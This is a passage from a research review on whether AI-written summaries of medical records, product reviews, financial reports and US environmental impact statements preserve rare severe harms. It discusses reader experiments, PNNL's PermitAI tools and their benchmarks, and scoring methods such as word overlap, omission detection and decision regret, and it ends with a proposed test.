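- Another asked about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the reader then chose answers opposite to the review's finding of little or no effect.
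- A third discussed two drugs that loosen mucus. The chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two. The test question was about safety concerns in children under two, and the reader picked the older group.

These are single cases, and the five people whose scores fell by more than one point had averaged 11 out of 12 on the expert summaries, so some decline was likely anyway. Still, the first and third readers missed information about harm after a conversation about something else. In the invented town, a councillor who asks about jobs, noise and the start date could get accurate, well-written answers and never learn about the 1% chance of catastrophe. Requiring the model to include the worst outcome in every personalised summary could prevent this, but Chan and colleagues did not test such a rule.

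### Understanding what could go wrong

The table groups the comparisons so far by what the researchers measured. Some compare AI summaries with human summaries, and others with original medical records.

| Outcome | AI text did better | No clear difference | Human text did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking or self-rated understanding | Ágústsdóttir and colleagues; Chan and colleagues; trials of CT reports and discharge notes | Guo and colleagues | None |
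| Recall | None | Guo and colleagues | None |
| Correct answers to questions | Chan and colleagues; discharge notes; the five kinds of medical record | None | Guo and colleagues |
| Understanding of harms | None | None | None |
| Choice | None | None | None |

The row for harms is empty because none of these results is a separate score for questions about harm. Total scores are a poor substitute. In Feinberg and colleagues' test of a simplified consent form, for example, total scores rose but scores on side effects barely changed. Guo and colleagues asked three questions, about a study's purpose, methods and main results. A councillor could answer similar questions about the town's project after reading a summary that omitted the worst case.

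Chan and colleagues asked some questions about adverse events, but they report only totals. They also required that every question be answerable from the expert-written summary, so the test could not cover a harm that the expert had left out. They published their data, so another team could easily pick out the questions about harm and compare the two settings, though with 50 readers the comparison could detect only a large difference.

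The closest evidence is the Turkish trial described earlier, which tested a conversation with GPT-3. It is still unknown whether people who read an AI summary on their own understand the rare, severe harms better or worse than people with the full document.

### What readers choose

The closest experiment on choice, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), tested the short AI summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. The researchers asked 278 American adults to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it. They did this first after seeing Amazon's title, picture and description, again after reading either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers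 randomly assigned whether the summary or the reviews came first.

They also varied whether each source was favourable. To make a negative summary of the camera, for example, they kept the sentence structure and turned praise for its picture quality into complaints. So some participants read a summary that agreed with the reviews, and others read one that contradicted them.

AI summaries and customer reviews both moved people's ratings, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Reading order mattered most. People tended to stick with their impression from whichever source they read first, and only the reviews could overturn it. An AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also said the reviews were more helpful,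 but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

If this carries over to public decisions, reading the summary first, as people normally do, is the risky order. A councillor could correct a false impression only by going on to read the technical report. The strong effect of negative summaries suggests that including a sentence about a disaster would influence readers, and that an AI model that tones down a warning weakens the part most likely to change their minds.

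Choosing a dog leash is very different from deciding about a dam. Nobody in the experiment bought anything, the choices didn't involve a small chance of disaster, and there was no right answer to measure regret against. The researchers created the conflicts between the summaries and the reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real AI summary would change a purchase. It does show that people can misjudge how much a summary influenced them, which is a reason not to rely on surveys that ask them.

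Two other studies touch on decisions. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), five financial experts and eight finance students read a neutral summary of a company's earnings call, written by either GPT-4 or a journalist, and decided whether to increase or decrease their holding of the stock. They then read an analysis that argued for one side and decided again. After reading GPT-4's analyses, they changed their minds at reported rates of 15.6% to 31.3%. These rates measure how persuasive the analyses were. No group decided from the full earnings call, so the study cannot show whether the summaries led people to decisions the call would not have supported.

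The other study involved real patients, but they weren't using the summaries to make a real decision. In *The use of large language models*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) gave 13 patients GPT-4 summaries, edited by an oncologist, of the consent forms for five cancer studies. The patients were joining one of the five studies and read its summary after the usual consent discussion. Across all five studies, patients agreed in 42 of 65 possible answers that the summary gave enough information to decide whether to contact the research team. They disagreed in 2, and the rest were neutral or missing. Patients who had not read the other four consent forms could say only whether those summaries seemed sufficient.

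There appears to be no published experiment comparing the choices of people who read an AI summary with those of people who read its source, on a matter as consequential as an operation, a clinical trial or a local vote. Many researchers assume that summaries affect choices. Alessa and colleagues, for example, assume that a change of tone will influence the reader's decision, but they tested no readers.

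The two experiments described earlier that used AI models in place of readers had different results. Compressing financial reports often changed the verdict, while omissions from an AI assistant's short answers did little or no harm. People could respond differently from the models in both experiments. For example, a patient can phone a relative who had the same operation, which the models could not do.

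The heartburn-drug trial suggests that the missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could replace the trial's facts box with an AI summary and its small print with the full document, then see which readers more often pick the better drug. Choices that involve a rare catastrophe would be harder to test. Sensible people can disagree about whether to accept a 1% risk, so researchers would have to compare the choices of whole groups.

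## Are AI summaries of environmental reviews in use, and have they been tested?

Nearly all the AI texts in these experiments were about medicine or shopping, but US agencies are also trying out AI on environmental reviews. The main project is PermitAI, which the Department of Energy began in 2023 at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). PNNL reports more than 700 testers in its project slides, *PermitAI*. Staff from agencies including the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have joined or are joining. The White House encouraged such trials in its 2025 AI plan, but PNNL is still looking for partners or money to develop the tools further.

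The tools draw on a library of more than 140,000 documents that agencies wrote under NEPA.

| Tool | What it does | Text that people read in place of a source |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | Finds past reviews by keyword, topic or place | None |
| ChatNEPA | Answers questions about past reviews, summarises and compares them | Answers and summaries, for officials |
| CommentNEPA | Summarises letters from the public and sorts the concerns in them | Summaries of letters, for officials |
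| WriteNEPA | Drafts sections of reviews from technical sources | Draft sections, for officials and later the public |
| EngageNEPA | Lists public meetings and where to send comments | Only addresses and similar details |

PNNL built these tools mainly for federal staff, so residents do not use most of them directly. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes search functions for the public and companies as a future step. But residents will read the impact statements that WriteNEPA helps draft, and each section of those already summarizes longer studies. If a draft leaves out a rare accident and no expert puts it back, no summary of the statement can include it.

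A resident can also upload a published impact statement to an ordinary chatbot and ask for a summary. PNNL researchers have published tests of AI for answering questions, drafting sections and sorting comments, but they didn't score that kind of summary in any of the three.

### Answering questions about impact statements

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*, Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a test called NEPAQuAD from nine environmental impact statements, the longest nearly 900 pages. Experts chose ten passages from each statement, and GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about every passage. The researchers discarded faulty ones, leaving 1,590 questions. Experts checked 100 of these and judged 93% of the answers correct.

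Five models answered the questions in four conditions: with no document, with the whole document, with three passages that a search program picked, or with the passage the question came from.

| Model | No document | Whole document | Three retrieved passages | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 66% | 75% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63% | 66% | 75% | 81% |
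| Mistral 7B | 65% | 62% | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66% | 60% | 74% | 73% |

The scores with no document look high partly because half the questions needed only a yes or no, which a model can often guess. Having the whole document hardly helped, and three of the models did worse with it. GPT-4 and Claude were given only about the first 128,000 tokens of each statement, roughly a fifth of the longest one, so they could not have found answers in the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for every page, but it gained only 3 points from the whole document, compared with 18 from the right passage, so it evidently understood the passages much better than it could find them.

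All five models are now out of date, and their successors may be better at searching long documents. The test is still relevant to severe outcomes, because a summariser has to find the one line in a long report that mentions a disaster. But NEPAQuAD would not detect a summary that left the line out, because the models only answered questions they were given. A model could correctly answer "How likely is the dam to fail?" yet never mention the dam in a two-page summary. The experts also chose passages by hand to avoid poor ones, such as parts of appendices. Under the current page limits, an appendix may be the only place with the accident calculations.

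### Drafting sections

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes a harder test that OpenAI and PNNL worked on together. Nineteen experts turned sections of 22 published impact statements into 102 writing tasks. The average section had 1,266 words and drew on six references. For each task, an expert wrote instructions and a marking scheme.

Three coding agents then wrote the sections. These are AI systems that programmers use, and they can open files, search the web and revise their own work. Each agent wrote every section five times, and three AI models scored each draft from 1 to 5 against the published section. For 25 of the tasks, the experts also scored each agent's highest-scoring draft.

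| Agent and model | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall | Experts' overall score for the best drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 |

A score of 3 means a draft is partly correct, and a 4 means it is mostly correct with minor omissions. All three agents scored at least a point higher on clarity than on accuracy, so clear writing could make their drafts seem more accurate than they were. The experts thought some of Claude Code's drafts were as good as the published sections or better. Some of Codex's drafts would have taken more work to fix than writing the section from scratch. Newer models have since replaced all three.

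According to OpenAI (2026), the experts found that coding agents could save 1 to 5 hours on each subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. Acharya and colleagues' paper does not include this estimate and reports only how long the agents took, on average 8 to 14 minutes. If 5 hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours, and the experts would still spend 28 hours on it. That saving is modest, and it leaves time to check a draft against its sources. OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks, but a 15% saving on drafting could not achieve that alone.

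DraftNEPABench could detect that a draft had left out a possible disaster, but only if the expert had included that disaster in the marking scheme. Five of the 102 tasks concerned public health and safety, although accidents can also come up in sections on water or waste. Even if the scheme covered accidents, the penalty for omitting them could be small. The paper prints a scheme with nine criteria for a section on land use. If a similar scheme devoted one of nine equal criteria to accidents, a draft that left them out but was otherwise perfect would score 1 on that criterion and 5 on the others. Its average would be 4.6, which is higher than any agent's average in the test.

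The marking also rewards drafts for being "nonspeculative". That is reasonable for a section on land use, but a marker could treat a severe outcome with no known probability as speculation. Officials criticized the old worst case rule as speculative for the same reason. A draft that included such an outcome could score lower than one that omitted it, particularly if the published section had omitted it too.

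### Sorting public comments

Agencies must consider public comments on a draft impact statement, and some projects attract thousands of letters. An outside engineer can use such a letter to raise a danger that the agency has dismissed. The tool CommentNEPA summarises each letter, then lists its concerns with supporting quotations. It assigns each concern to one or more categories, such as "cultural resources", and writes a summary of each category with references to the letters. Software checks that each quotation appears in the letter, so its output should not contain made-up quotations.

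*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) compared the tool's output with work that experts had already done on four projects. The table shows the share of the experts' choices that the tool also made.

| Project | Letters | Sentences the experts selected | Categories the experts assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel factory, South Carolina | 49 | 47.0% | 57.1% |
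| Comanche Peak nuclear plant | 82 | 30.1% | 42.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 17.9% | 48.9% |
| Solar power on western public land | 1,198 | 23.5% | 50.7% |
| All | 1,616 | 23.1% | 49.9% |

The 23.1% figure understates the tool's performance because experts often select a whole letter as a single comment, whereas CommentNEPA looks for the few sentences that best support each concern. The experts had selected 74% of the sentences it quoted.

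For example, the writer of one letter in the paper opposed the government's preferred solar plan and wanted development kept to disturbed land near power lines. The expert selected the entire excerpt. CommentNEPA recorded two concerns, the acreage at stake and the writer's preferred alternative, and supported them with four quotations. These concerns represent the writer's position fairly, but neither mentions the warning that opening up undisturbed land would invite lawsuits.

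The tool's errors in assigning categories are harder to excuse. It matched half of the experts' categories. Raab and colleagues argue that this is good when there are up to 62 to choose from, and it is far better than chance. But if the misses are spread evenly, an official who read only the letters the tool filed under dam safety would miss about half of those that experts would have put there. The tool also added categories, and 62% of those it assigned were ones the experts had not used for that letter.

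The tool also found a smaller share of the experts' sentences in longer letters. Raab and colleagues offer several explanations, including that models have difficulty finding details in long texts, and say it remains unclear whether critical information is lost. A hydrologist's letter about a rare failure would probably be long.

This audit would count a missing warning the same as any other sentence that the experts selected and the tool did not. It did not score the summaries of letters and categories, which busy officials are most likely to read. Raab and colleagues also ran the tool without the expert feedback it is meant to learn from, so the version that agencies now use may do better. PNNL says that in more than ten real cases CommentNEPA sorted comments much as experts did and saved an average of 94% of the time, but the slides give no accuracy figure.

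### Objections and replies

Environmental campaigners object to using old reviews as models for new ones. Past statements can contain outdated assumptions or neglect the concerns of Native American tribes, and an AI model that relies on them could repeat those faults faster than people did. PermitAI's developers acknowledge that it does not record whether a court later found a statement inadequate. OpenAI warns that models may not point out incomplete or outdated sources unless told to.

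Old documents might sometimes be better models for describing severe outcomes, though. PermitAI's library covers more than 50 years, including the years when the worst case rule applied. A tool that imitated statements from those years might be more likely to mention a disaster than one that imitated statements from 2026.

Another objection is that public comments are one of the few ways for residents to speak directly to the people making a decision, and an AI model may misread them. Raab and colleagues warn that agencies could face lawsuits and lose public trust if AI misconstrues or ignores people's concerns. They recommend giving the model only narrow tasks, leaving the sequence of steps to ordinary software, and storing every instruction and output so that experts can trace a summary back to the comment letters. They prefer this to autonomous agents for work with serious consequences.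 DraftNEPABench, from the same laboratory, tested autonomous agents with unrestricted access to their tools, though in an experiment and not a real review. If agencies adopt such agents, the agents will be harder to audit than the system that Raab and colleagues recommend.

Lawyers worry most about who is responsible for the result. Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025) argues that courts may strike down an AI-assisted impact statement if nobody can trace its reasoning. Saren also expects closer scrutiny because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That ruling may matter less when a document omits a possible disaster, because such omissions usually concern how deeply the agency studied a problem, and the Court told judges in 2025 to defer to agencies on that question. Saren recommends AI systems that can explain their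 output and human checks at critical stages. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* similarly advises documenting any use of AI and supervising it to prevent invented content and gaps in the data.

Acharya, one of the developers, says in PNNL's release that the systems "still require human oversight". How well this oversight works depends on how the experts check the drafts. The specialists in the Beijing study missed invented content when they gave only general scores, and an expert reviewing a fluent draft about a dam could make the same mistake.

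Schramm (2026), in *Beyond the hype*, a presentation by an environmental consultant, says that agencies are receiving AI-generated reports with invented citations, wrong references to regulations and generic text that does not describe the site. Schramm gives no examples, and there does not appear to be a published case that names an impact statement with such errors. The nearest well-known case is a US government health report. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, found that it cited papers that did not exist, which experts called a hallmark of AI. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026), a notice from a society of environmental journalists, reports that former officials have warned that courts may overturn federal rules written with AI.

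Invented citations are at least easy to find, because a reader can look them up. Schramm warns that "a complete sentence is not a complete analysis" and would not have AI draft full sections, but sees a use for it in checking them. A model could compare the sections of a long statement and flag contradictions, such as an appendix that gives a 1% chance of dam failure and a main text that calls the dam safe.

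### What carries over from medicine

Some of the medical findings probably apply to environmental reviews because they concern how models rewrite individual sentences. A model that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" for a patient may well turn "the slope may be unstable" into "the slope is unstable", or leave out the warning. The finding that plain-language versions repeat the spin in their sources should also apply, and may matter more here, since the agency or company writing an impact statement often wants the project to go ahead.

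A low omission rate on consent forms is no reason to expect one on impact statements, because summarizing an impact statement cuts far more of the text. ChatGPT-4o kept three-quarters of the words when it rewrote the Korean surgical forms. A two-page summary of a 150-page impact statement keeps little more than 1%, compared with 4% in the experiment on financial reports. The model also has to find the severe outcome in a long document, which NEPAQuAD suggests is difficult.

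The evidence that AI versions improve readers' understanding also doesn't transfer easily to impact statements. People learned much more from AI versions of hospital notes than from the originals, and the Joliet students show that impact statements have similar room for improvement. But an impact statement compares several alternatives across dozens of subjects, and readers who understand the noise and traffic better may still know nothing about the dam.

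The advice on wording risks needs changing too. "Of every 1,000 people who have this operation, 10 die" describes separate patients, most of whom will be fine. With a 1% chance of dam failure, the whole lower town will probably be safe, but if the dam fails, everyone there is in danger at once. A resident who reads "10 in 1,000" might think that ten people would be affected. "If 100 towns built this project, about one would suffer a catastrophic failure" is more accurate, though nobody seems to have tested how residents understand it.

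A patient who agrees to an operation gets both its benefits and its risks. In the invented town, everybody might share the $10 million while the people below the dam bear nearly all the danger. A summary that gave the right probability and cost could still mislead the council if it left out whose homes were at risk. Medical checklists seldom cover who bears the risk, because in medicine it is usually the patient.

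## How can a summary be tested for what a decision needs?

If a tester's checklist omits who bears the risk, a summary that also omits it can still get full marks. Every method of scoring summaries has a similar gap. Researchers compare a summary's words with a reference summary, check its claims against the source, look for omissions, check whether it contains the answers to a set of questions, or study what readers decide. Programs can do most of this scoring with little effort. Studying decisions takes more work, and few researchers have tried it, but it comes closest to testing what a lay decision maker needs.

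### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the best-known automatic score, compares a summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote for the same document. One common version counts the words they share:

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference for the invented town is the two original sentences plus the one about the catastrophe, 39 words in all. The two-sentence summary shares 21 words with it and scores 2 × 21 ÷ (21 + 39) = 0.70. An AI summary that repeated all three sentences but wrote "million" instead of "billion" in the last one would share 38 words and score 0.97. Councillors who read it would think the worst case was $1.5 million and vote yes.

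The score also depends on who wrote the reference. If that person left out the catastrophe, a summary that includes it loses points. Newer scores such as BERTScore compare meanings instead of exact words, but they still need a reference. Sparck Jones (1998) doubted in *Automatic summarising* that a human summary is always the best standard, because automatic document indexes had worked as well as manual ones that looked quite different.

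ROUGE and BERTScore do not reliably indicate omissions. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, counted the facts that language models left out of each summary of a conversation between a doctor and a patient. The count did not correlate significantly with either score for GPT-4's summaries. For summaries by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, higher scores were associated with somewhat fewer omissions.

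### Checking each claim

Faithfulness checks don't need a reference summary. A program splits the summary being tested into single claims, compares each with the source, and reports the share that the source supports. The source supports both claims in the town's summary, so the summary scores 100%.

A high score for faithfulness or clarity can accompany a nearly useless summary. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, had models write daily reports from sensors in the homes of people with dementia. They defined the events that mattered by rule, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90 beats per minute, and counted how many the report mentioned:

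recall = abnormal events mentioned ÷ abnormal events in the data

The usual scores for clarity and consistency can favor the worse reports. Reports that Llama-3-8B wrote from the raw readings scored 4 out of 5 for clarity from an AI judge and 0.57 on an automatic consistency measure, but mentioned none of the abnormal events. Reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from charts mentioned 45.7% of those events, but scored only 2.71 for clarity and 0.38 for consistency.

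The comparison shows that the usual scores can rank summaries in the wrong order, though it is not a fair test of the models against each other, because the charts had the danger thresholds marked on them. Recall also has the weakness of giving a slightly fast pulse the same weight as a dangerous one.

### Looking for omissions

Claim checks test for invented statements, which are less common than omissions, at least in hospitals. *OmitEHR* cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements.

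Schumacher and colleagues designed MED-OMIT to weigh omissions as well as count them. An AI model lists the facts in the conversation being summarised, marks those missing from the summary, and suggests up to ten possible diagnoses. It then rates how much each missing fact matters to those diagnoses, giving a penalty of 1 for a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for anything else. In one example, a summary for a tired, dizzy patient left out her low haemoglobin (penalty 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and her trip to the mountains of Vermont (0.1).

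A fact can also earn a penalty for being the only clue to something:

penalty for a fact = the larger of its importance and 1 ÷ (number of facts that point to the same thing)

Omitting the Vermont trip would normally be trivial and carry a penalty of 0.1, but the penalty would rise to 1 if a doctor suspected Lyme disease and nothing else in the conversation pointed to it. This rule catches omissions about unlikely possibilities that an overall rating of importance would miss, so it is well suited to testing whether a summary conveys unlikely bad outcomes. However, it ignores severity. Omitting the only clue to a mild allergy counts as much as omitting the only clue to cancer, and ten trivial omissions count as much as one critical one.

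Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with 80% of the system's decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the system's rating and only had to change it if they disagreed.

OmitEHR instead learns which sentences of a record matter from the summaries that clinicians wrote for 5,000 past hospital stays. For a new patient, it picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences and has an AI model check whether the summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when GPT-5-mini judged what mattered. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

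These results show how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system missed. Counting those would have meant reading about 580 sentences per patient. Some other review tools set a statistical limit on such errors. The clinicians also saw no decoys, so nobody knows how often they would have confirmed an omission that didn't matter.

Both systems serve doctors. A version for lay decision makers would have to weigh each missing fact by its effect on the reader's choice, rather than its effect on a diagnosis or a colleague's notes.

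### Asking questions

Another approach is to write questions from the source and check whether a person or a program can answer them from the summary. In Guo and colleagues' crowd study, the only automatic score that predicted readers' comprehension used this method.

The result of a test depends on who writes the questions. Readers of the town's summary can correctly answer "How much will the town gain?" and "What is the chance of $20 million in damage?" The summary fails only if a question asks about the worst outcome, and readers will then write "$20 million", which is 75 times too low, instead of leaving the answer blank. A tester should therefore count confident wrong answers separately from "the text doesn't say", because a reader who knows that something is missing can look for it.

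### Agreement and regret

Sparck Jones argued that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing what it is for. Her example was a service that sends public librarians short summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. She thought the proper test would be whether librarians made the same decisions from the summaries as from the full reviews, although it would be easy to check that the summaries include the right administrative details. She expected the proper test to need a large study, since prices also affect what librarians buy, and she noted that a poor review might not support a decision at all.

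To write her test in symbols, let D be the full document, S the summary, and a(D) and a(S) the choices a reader would make after understanding each.

decision agreement = share of readers for whom a(S) = a(D)

When Lee and colleagues compressed financial reports, 31.5% of a model's verdicts changed. Verdicts from the compressed and full reports therefore agreed 68.5% of the time, against 93% when the same model reread the full report. For transcripts of companies' calls with investors, agreement was 75.1%, against 94.3%. Rereading is the baseline because verdicts from a summary can't be expected to match those from its source more often than verdicts from two readings of the source match each other. Alessa and colleagues similarly calculated how often summaries changed a text's tone, but they compared labels for texts, not choices.

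Lee and colleagues also measured smaller movements:

shift = ½ × the sum, over all choices, of |probability after S − probability after D|

If a councillor's chance of voting yes rises from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.3, even though a no vote is still more likely. In the financial reports, the average shift was 0.153 after compression and 0.050 after rereading. Lee and colleagues also compared four models' summaries of the same documents. Summaries from any two models led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time, so a good result for one model's summary is weak evidence about another's.

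Agreement treats every changed choice as equally bad, whereas regret measures the cost:

regret = V(a(D)) − V(a(S))

V is the average value of a choice, calculated with the probabilities in the full document. Refusing the town's project is worth $0, and accepting it is worth $10 million − $16.8 million = −$6.8 million. Councillors who choose by average value refuse if they understand the report but accept after reading the summary, so the regret is 0 − (−6.8) = $6.8 million. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.6% instead of 1%, and the chance of no damage were 0.4 percentage points higher, the regret would be only $0.8 million.

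Two different sentences, one giving the gain and the other the 1% chance of catastrophe, would have led to the right vote, so the two-sentence limit did not cause this regret. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026), a study of AI agents that store summaries for later use, makes a similar comparison. Its "write-time regret" measures how far a summary written in advance falls short of the best one in hindsight.

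Calculating regret requires a choice, but a tester can measure coverage from the text alone. The technical report gives three outcomes: no damage, $20 million and $1.5 billion. The summary includes the $20 million and implies the chance of no damage, so it covers two of the three. Weighting each outcome by its expected damage gives a very different result:

loss-weighted coverage = expected damage from the outcomes in the summary ÷ total expected damage

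| Test | Calculation | The town's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2 × 21 ÷ 60 | 0.70 |
| Supported claims | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Outcomes covered | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Loss-weighted coverage | $1.8 million ÷ $16.8 million | 11% |
| Decision agreement, for councillors who weigh averages | no after the report, yes after the summary | 0% |
| Regret | 0 − (−$6.8 million) | $6.8 million |

Low loss-weighted coverage is a sign that a summary may lead to a bad decision, but it isn't proof. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, the summary would still cover only 55% of the expected damage, but the town should vote yes and the regret would be zero. The score can also be too high. A summary that calls the catastrophe "unlikely" covers 100% of the expected damage even if it omits the 1% probability.

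### What experiments on decisions have found

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, built a program that writes summaries to preserve a decision. The task was to predict a restaurant's average rating after 50 Yelp reviews from the text of its first ten. They trained a model to make the prediction from all ten reviews, and then had the program pick sentences that met three criteria:

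- **Decision faithfulness.** The model should make nearly the same prediction from the summary, f(S), as from the full text, f(D). The program minimises the logarithm of |f(S) − f(D)|.
- **Decision representativeness.** The model also makes a prediction from each sentence alone. The spread of those predictions should be similar in the summary and the full text, so that a summary of mixed reviews contains both praise and complaints.
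- **Textual non-redundancy.** The sentences should not repeat one another.

The average squared difference between the two predictions was 0.0005, compared with about 0.34 to 0.37 for methods that looked only at the text. The program chose its sentences to make this difference small, so the low figure is less impressive.

Human readers saw summaries of two restaurants with the same early rating and guessed which would do better later. They were right 54.7% of the time with Hsu and Tan's summaries, the only result significantly better than chance, and 49 to 51% of the time with three other kinds. With about 600 guesses for each kind, even the four-point lead over randomly chosen sentences could be due to chance. The experiment could not measure decision agreement for people because no group read the full reviews. People in the pilot studies had found ten reviews too much to read.

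Representativeness should help a summary keep ordinary bad news. Two of the text-only methods mostly chose positive sentences, whereas Hsu and Tan's program kept complaints. But representativeness would do little to keep a catastrophe in the summary if an environmental impact statement mentions it only once, because one sentence among thousands hardly changes the overall distribution.

A more basic problem with decision faithfulness is that the one-word summary "Refuse" would give the town perfect agreement and no regret while telling the councillors nothing about the project. They could not tell whether the writer had weighed the risk as they would. A test of decisions therefore has to ask readers what they believe as well as what they choose.

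Choices can also be judged by how they turn out. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had three experienced investors and three AI models pick stocks using market reports by either journalists or GPT-4o, and checked the picks against prices within a day. The human investors made an average of 1.36 decisions to sell with the journalists' morning reports, but only 0.56 and 0.96 with two versions of GPT-4o's reports. A fluency score would not show this difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI text may favour good news.

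Outcomes are a much worse guide when the risk is a rare disaster. Of 100 towns that accepted the project, about 99 would never see the catastrophe, and their councillors would seem to have chosen well. For such risks, a tester has to calculate regret from the probabilities in the document.

### A test that someone could run

A research team could test consequence summaries in five steps:

1. **List the outcomes.** Before anyone sees a summary, two people who know the subject read the full document and list each outcome, its probability, its severity and who would bear it. They include severe outcomes however unlikely.
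2. **Mark what survives.** For each outcome, they record whether the summary gives it with its probability, gives it without one, or omits it. They then calculate plain and loss-weighted coverage.
3. **Divide readers at random.** One group of lay readers gets the summary, another gets the full document, and a third gets the full document with a lesson on it and has to pass a quiz.
4. **Ask for a choice, then for estimates.** Readers vote first. Then they write down the worst thing that could happen, how likely it is and what it would cost, and finally the highest chance of it that they would accept.
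5. **Compare the groups.** The gap between the summary group and the taught group shows what the summary lost. The gap between the summary group and the untaught document group shows whether the summary is better than what people have now.

The lesson is necessary because, as the Joliet experiment showed, people can read a document and learn very little. The lesson could also bias the result, since a teacher who spent ten minutes on the dam would frighten the class, so the team could write it from the list in step 1 and have both a supporter and an opponent of the project check it. The vote has to come before the estimates because readers would learn from a question about the worst outcome that there is one.

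In an invented example, 70% of the summary group vote yes, compared with 20% of the taught group. Since readers were assigned to groups at random, at least half of the summary group must have voted differently than they would have if taught. If 60% of the group that read the document without teaching also vote yes, the summary is only ten points worse than the document residents would otherwise struggle through.

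The closest precedent is *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010), a trial of 1,528 people conducted with Norway's national broadcaster in 2004 and 2005. Participants imagined being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure and about a 70 in 1,000 chance of a stroke or heart attack over ten years. A drug would cut that chance by a fifth. They rated how much they cared about avoiding the disease, the side effects and the inconvenience, read one of three short texts or none, and chose whether to take the drug. Then everyone saw all three texts and fuller information, and chose again.

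| First text | Would take the drug at first | After fuller information | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| Number who get the disease in ten years | 66.4% | 45.8% | 28.2% |
| Number who get the disease each year | 62.8% | 48.9% | 19.1% |
| Number who escape the disease in ten years | 55.9% | 39.7% | 23.8% |

Overall, the share choosing the drug fell from 66.6% to 46.9%, and 26.4% of people changed their answer. A short text can therefore lead many people to a choice they would drop once they knew more.

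The trial also shows why the test needs separate groups. Everyone had the same information by the end, but the final choices still differed between groups by up to 13 points, probably because people held on to their first impressions. Asking the same people twice would therefore underestimate how much a summary had misled them. Comparing each person's two answers can also change which text looks best. People who read yearly figures changed their answers least, but the text about escaping the disease produced first choices closest to what everyone chose later.

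Carling and colleagues estimated that they needed about 350 people per group. Detecting a ten-point difference in votes, such as 50% against 60%, takes about 390 per group, or roughly 1,170 readers for three groups. That is feasible for one document, but a claim about AI summaries in general would need many documents and several models. Detecting differences in readers' estimates of the worst outcome would probably take far fewer people.

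### Whose values set the weights?

Regret depends on how bad each outcome is, and the people running the test should not decide that alone. *What is risk?*, a paper on assessing the risk of tooth decay, describes a sensible division of labour in which experts identify the possible consequences and their probabilities, and decision makers judge how much those consequences matter to them and whether they can bear them.

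British practice treats disclosure in a similar way. *Achieving good‐quality consent* explains that since the Montgomery case, a doctor's duty to disclose a risk has depended on a patient-centred test rather than on what other doctors would accept. Official guidance also tells doctors to discuss serious risks even if they are very unlikely, which is why step 1 of the summary test includes them.

The regret from a vote can depend on the reader's values. In the version of the town's project with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, accepting is worth $700,000 on average. Suppose a councillor counts bankruptcy as a further harm of K million dollars, beyond the damage itself. Accepting is then worth 0.7 − 0.005 × K million dollars, which is negative if K is more than 140. If two councillors read the same summary, which omits the catastrophe, and both vote yes, the one with K = 500 has a regret of $1.8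 million and the one with K = 0 has none.

The tester should therefore report regret separately for different readers. The families below the dam need their own calculation, since they would bear most of the damage but share the gain with everyone else.

Few people could name their own K, so step 4 asks for the highest chance of disaster they would accept. The document gives a chance of 1 in 100, so a reader who votes yes but sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 has voted against their own standard. This check doesn't depend on the tester's values, though people may well give unreliable answers about such small probabilities.

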